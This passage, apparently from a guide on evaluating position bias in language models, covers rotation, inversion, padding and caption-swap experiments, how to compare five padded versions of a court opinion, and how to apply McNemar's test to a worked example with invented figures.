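| MS MARCO | A vector for each | Original | 0.316 | 0.276 |
| MS MARCO | A vector for each | Rotated | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| SQuAD | Query and passage together | Original | 0.892 | 0.884 |

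After ordinary training on MS MARCO, rotation lowered the scores by 10% and 13%. On SQuAD it lowered the score by only 1%, although it broke those passages in the same way. Breaking the passages therefore seems to do little harm, and most of the loss on MS MARCO probably comes from answers moving away from the start. SQuAD is not a perfect control, because its models searched about 20,000 passages rather than nearly 9 million, and an easier task may hide some damage.

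Training on rotated passages removed the gap on MS MARCO but slightly lowered scores on the original passages. An evaluator who tested only those retrained models would have found no position bias.

Rotation moves the end of a text to the front, while copied padding puts a copy there and leaves the original in place. If the last 620 tokens of a 3,000-token opinion are used, the opening starts at token 621 either way, but the rotated opinion is still 3,000 tokens long and repeats nothing. For court opinions, it would make sense to cut between paragraphs so that sentences stay whole. Hofstätter and colleagues tried cutting between sentences, but too many of their web passages had no punctuation. Even a cut between paragraphs can put a court's ruling before the facts, and it moves the original ending away from a question that comes last.

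*SHAPE* (2021) tests translation models with a smaller rotation, moving the first of ten sentences to the end. Translation quality fell much less in a model trained with shifted position numbers than in one trained with ordinary ones.

A test can also change the position numbers and leave the text alone. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, numbered a sentence's tokens from 101, for example, instead of 1, with nothing in front except the usual start markers. GPT-2, OPT and BART became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while RoBERTa's performance fell less. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when the numbers were not shifted.

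Shifting every token's position number without adding text separates the effect of the number from everything else that padding changes, but it works only for models that learn a separate vector for each position. Rotary encodings, which many current models use, depend on the distance between tokens, so adding 100 to every position number changes nothing. To test those models, an evaluator has to move or add text.

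### Inverted laws and paired book summaries

In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) rearranged two existing datasets to make the first 512 tokens less useful. EURLEX contains European Union laws, and the task is to choose each law's subjects from 4,271 labels. The header and the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, come first and carry most of the relevant information. Inverted EURLEX reverses the order of the sections, so the main body comes first.

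The other dataset contains plot summaries of books, with 227 possible genres. Paired Book Summary joins two summaries into one document, and a model has to find the genres of both. This doubles the average length from 574 to 1,149 tokens.

Jaiswal and Milios later tested their own model, ChunkBERT, on the same datasets, as they describe in *Breaking the Token Barrier* (2023). It runs BERT on each 128-token chunk and then combines the results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for documents of more than 512 tokens:

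| Model | EURLEX | Inverted EURLEX | Book summaries | Paired summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens | 66.8 | 62.9 | 60.6 | 52.2 |
| BERT, first 512 tokens plus random sentences | 67.0 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 56.8 |
| Longformer | 44.7 | 47.0 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| ChunkBERT | 64.9 | 62.9 | 57.8 | 57.7 |

BERT could take in only 512 tokens, so inverting the laws gave it different text, mostly from the main body. Its loss of 3.9 points on the inverted laws therefore does not measure position bias. Longformer, which could take in 4,096 tokens, did slightly better on the inverted laws, but it did so badly on both versions that the difference means little.

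ChunkBERT lost 2 points under inversion even though its last step keeps the strongest match for each pattern wherever it occurs in the document. A loss of this size may therefore have little to do with a preference for the start. Inversion also changes which sentences share a chunk, and neither paper gives margins of error for these scores.

The inverted dataset has its own training set of 45,000 laws, so the models apparently trained on laws in inverted order. Their scores therefore show how well a model can learn that order. To find out whether a model relies on the opening, an evaluator should train it on ordinary laws and test it on inverted ones, as Hofstätter and colleagues did with rotated passages.

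Inversion keeps each section intact but puts a law's provisions before its title and reasons. Pairing leaves the summaries unchanged, but it creates a document about two unrelated books, usually adds genres for the model to identify, and halves the number of training documents. A drop in score from one column to the next could therefore have several causes. Comparing models within the paired dataset avoids this problem. BERT was 0.9 points ahead of Longformer on single summaries and 6.6 points behind on paired ones, as we would expect if BERT often missed the second summary. MS MARCO FarRelevant, the collection with late evidence, shows a similar effect in document search.

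### Captions that begin with a summary

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) swapped caption sentences to study models that match images with captions. Long captions usually begin with a sentence that sums up the whole image, followed by details. In one set of such captions, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered Long-CLIP's image-retrieval accuracy by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points.

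The swap leaves the caption's length and content unchanged, so the 9.7-point loss comes from the order. Part of the loss may occur because the sentences no longer follow on from one another. Deleting the summary sentence also removes information, which helps explain the larger loss. The sentence was still useful in fourth place, where accuracy was about 7 points higher than without it.

The swap also helps show whether models favour the first position or text that reads like an opening. After the swap, early tokens still received the most attention, but the summary sentence received more than other text usually did that far into a caption. Both explanations therefore seem partly right for these models. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that the summary sentence attracts attention because it contains more information.

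The researchers also ran a padding test, putting one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence captions. Accuracy fell in all four models, and fell sharply in Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 after only one or two copies. They did not report a version with the copies after the caption, so some of the fall could come from the extra length or the repetition.

To reduce the bias, they trained a model on each full caption and on a second version of it. They built this second version in three steps, leaving out the opening sentence, then keeping only a random selection of the others, then putting a random number of blank padding tokens in front. The table shows how often the model found the right image as they added each step:

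| Second version of the caption | Short captions (COCO) | Long captions (Urban1k) | Long captions (DOCCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence only, as in Long-CLIP | 40.6% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Everything except the opening sentence | 42.2% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Random selection of those sentences | 41.9% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| The same with padding in front | 43.0% | 93.0% | 79.7% |

Leaving out the opening sentence produced nearly all of the improvement on long captions. Padding added about a point on short captions and had mixed effects on long ones. With all three steps, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. When the researchers started from SigLIP or SigLIP2, the swap still lowered the score by more than 6 points.

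To make models rely less on openings, a dataset designer could therefore omit the opening from some training examples and move it in others. Omitting it is riskier for court opinions than for captions, because later paragraphs of an opinion often depend on the opening, and the label may be wrong without it.

### Five versions of each document

When the text has to stay in order, an evaluator can compare five versions of each document. The table uses the earlier example of a 3,000-token opinion whose last four paragraphs total 620 tokens:

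| Version | Where the opening starts | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Token 1 | 3,000 tokens |
| Copy of the ending in front | Token 621 | 3,620 tokens |
| The same copy at the end | Token 1 | 3,620 tokens |
| Unrelated text in front | Token 621 | 3,620 tokens |
| Opening deleted | Not in the input | About 2,400 tokens |

The model, prompt and questions stay the same in every version. The unrelated text should have as many tokens as that document's copy, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. For the last version, the evaluator deletes whole paragraphs from the start until the deleted text is about as long as the copy.

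Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it still mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Original and copy at the end | The effect of adding the copy while the opening stays first | Extra length and repetition |
| Copy at the end and copy in front | The effect of where the copy is | The opening's loss of first place, the ending's gain of it, and text out of order |
| Copy in front and unrelated text in front | The effect of what the added text contains | Repeated evidence, a change of subject and possible cues for "neutral" |
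| Original and opening deleted | How much the answers depend on the opening | Missing information, a shorter input and different text in first place |

Comparing the two placements of the copy gives the clearest evidence about position, because both versions contain the same tokens. If the question comes last, both versions also have the same text just before it, the opinion's final paragraphs.

The difference between the original and the version with the copy at the end is harder to interpret. Extra length can lower accuracy, and repetition can raise it, as happened when Leviathan and colleagues sent prompts twice, so if the two scores are equal, the effects may have cancelled out. A sixth version with unrelated text at the end would help, because it adds length without repeating anything. It would also show whether placement matters as much for unrelated text as for the copy.

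Ghaffari and colleagues separated the effects of length and position in a similar way, using lists of passages. When the passage containing the answer always came first, one model's accuracy hardly changed as the list grew from 10 to 20 to 30 passages. When the list was fixed at 20 passages, accuracy varied with that passage's position and was highest when it came first. Moving the evidence therefore lowered accuracy more than adding text after it did. The position test had only 40 questions, so the result is a useful example of the method but weak evidence about models in general.

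The copy at the end can also expose truncation. Suppose the software keeps only the first 512 tokens of every opinion. The model then receives the same text for the original and the copy at the end, so it should give the same answers to both. With the copy in front, it receives none of the opening. If the answers are identical with the copy at the end but performance drops sharply with the copy in front, that is a reason to check the token limit.

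The drop in score from deleting the opening is a rough upper limit on the drop from moving it. At worst, a model ignores an opening that is no longer at the start, which should lower the score about as much as deleting it. If moving the copy from the end to the front lowers the score by 9 points but deleting the opening lowers it by only 1, most of the 9-point drop must have another cause, such as confusion over the copied ruling.

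### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a model on 1,000 opinions, each with one hypothesis, and gets these results:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 |
| Copy at the end | 0.77 |
| Unrelated text in front | 0.70 |
| Copy in front | 0.68 |
| Opening deleted | 0.66 |

Copied padding in front lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.68, a loss of 12 points. It would be a mistake to attribute all 12 to the opening's new position, because the same copy at the end already costs 3:

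12 points = (0.80 − 0.77) + (0.77 − 0.68) = 3 points + 9 points

At most 9 of the 12 points can come from where the copy is. Those 9 points don't measure only the effect of moving the opening, because the ending has also moved into first place. Deleting the opening lowers the score by 14 points, so the opening's loss of position could account for all 9, but the scores alone don't prove that it does. If it does, the losses should be mostly on questions decided by passages in the opening, which the evaluator can check by marking the deciding passage for each question.

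Unrelated text in front scores 2 points higher than the copy. The position of the added text therefore seems to matter much more than its content, although a different unrelated text could give a different result.

### Testing the difference with McNemar's test

Because the model answers the same questions in every version, the evaluator can compare the answers one by one. For the two placements of the copy, the 1,000 opinions divide up like this:

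| | Right with copy in front | Wrong with copy in front |
|---|---|---|
| Right with copy at the end | 630 | 140 |
| Wrong with copy at the end | 50 | 180 |

The row and column totals give the two scores, 770 right with the copy at the end and 680 with it in front. In 810 cases, the placement did not change whether the answer was right. Only the other 190 cases give evidence about which placement is better.

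If placement had no effect, each of those 190 cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would expect about 95 on each side, with a standard deviation of √190 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.9. The actual figure of 140 is 45 above 95, or about 6.5 standard deviations. McNemar's test uses the square of this number, which is easier to calculate directly. If b and c are the numbers of cases that are right in only one version,

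χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (140 − 50)² ÷ (140 + 50) = 8,100 ÷ 190 ≈ 42.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If placement had no effect, a value as high as 42.6 would occur in fewer than one in a billion tests.

Some researchers use a slightly more cautious formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives this version, which produces 41.7 here. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as the software library in *evalci* (2026) does for fewer than 25 disagreements.

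Pairing the answers also makes the estimate more precise. The margin of error around the 9-point difference is about 2.6 points either way, but it would have been about 3.9 points if the evaluator had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 opinions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the exact test to compare two models, explains that pairing controls for each item's difficulty.

The test gives very different results for the smaller differences in the example, again with invented counts:

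| Comparison | Right only in first version | Right only in second version | Difference | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and copy at the end | 60 | 30 | 3 points | 10.0 |
| Copy at the end and copy in front | 140 | 50 | 9 points | 42.6 |
| Unrelated text and copy, both in front | 90 | 70 | 2 points | 2.5 |

The 2-point difference could easily be chance, so the evaluator shouldn't conclude that copied text does more harm than unrelated text. Running several tests also increases the risk of a false alarm. The evaluator can limit this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, χ² would have to exceed about 6.2, and it still does in the first two comparisons in the table.

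McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. LawngNLI pairs every opinion with twin hypotheses, and a model that misreads the opinion may get both wrong. Using one hypothesis from each pair avoids counting the same mistake twice.

Chat models can also give different answers to the same input. An evaluator can run the original version twice to see how many answers change even though the input hasn't. If the two runs disagree on 100 cases, many of the 190 disagreements between placements are probably noise. Noise should add about equally to the disagreements in each direction, so it makes a real difference between placements harder to detect but doesn't create one in a particular direction.

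### What to report

With the following information, a reader can judge whether a padding result is about position. The entries continue the invented example, assuming for simplicity that every opinion has the same length:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Shift of the opening | 620 tokens, or 17% of the padded input |
| Use of the context window | 3,620 of 128,000 tokens, or 3% |
| Truncation | No input exceeded the limit in any version |
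| Training | No fine-tuning on padded opinions; earlier training data unknown |
| Results | Accuracy for all five versions, with the number of disagreements for each comparison |
| Unrelated texts | Three texts, with an average score of 0.70 and a range of 0.67 to 0.72 |

Real opinions vary in length, so the report should give the median and range of the shift. It should also state how many documents the evaluator excluded because the copy contained the opening. If any inputs were too long, it should say which end the software dropped and how many documents this affected. It should give that count separately for each version, because padding can push a document over the limit when the original fits.

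Readers need to know how the model was trained, because a small loss after training on padded documents may show only that the model has learned the new layout, as in the rotation experiment.

Testing several padding texts matters because one text can give a misleading result. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of math problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8% of those placed in the middle when the padding was other problems with worked solutions. When the padding was Wikipedia and news text, it scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. DeepSeek-V3.2 did no worse in the middle than at the end when the padding was solved problems, but scored 14 to 22 points lower in the middle when the padding was unanswered problems.

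Wrong answers can help explain such results. Across the first five models in that study, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. Many of the errors in the middle therefore probably came from the filler. An evaluator can run a similar check on court opinions by testing whether the model's wrong label would be right for the padding.

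Lee and Son present results for several padding texts compactly by plotting the score without padding next to the average and full range across all padded versions. Results for different prompt wordings should be reported in a similar way. Fitch, who swapped both the order and the content of two conflicting texts, warns against quoting the size of a primacy bias from a single template.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* also recommends publishing the provider, the model settings and any results that show no effect. The paper used 50 problems per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%, so a test of that size can miss a sizeable loss in accuracy. Reporting the margin of error next to each difference lets readers see how large an effect the test could have missed.
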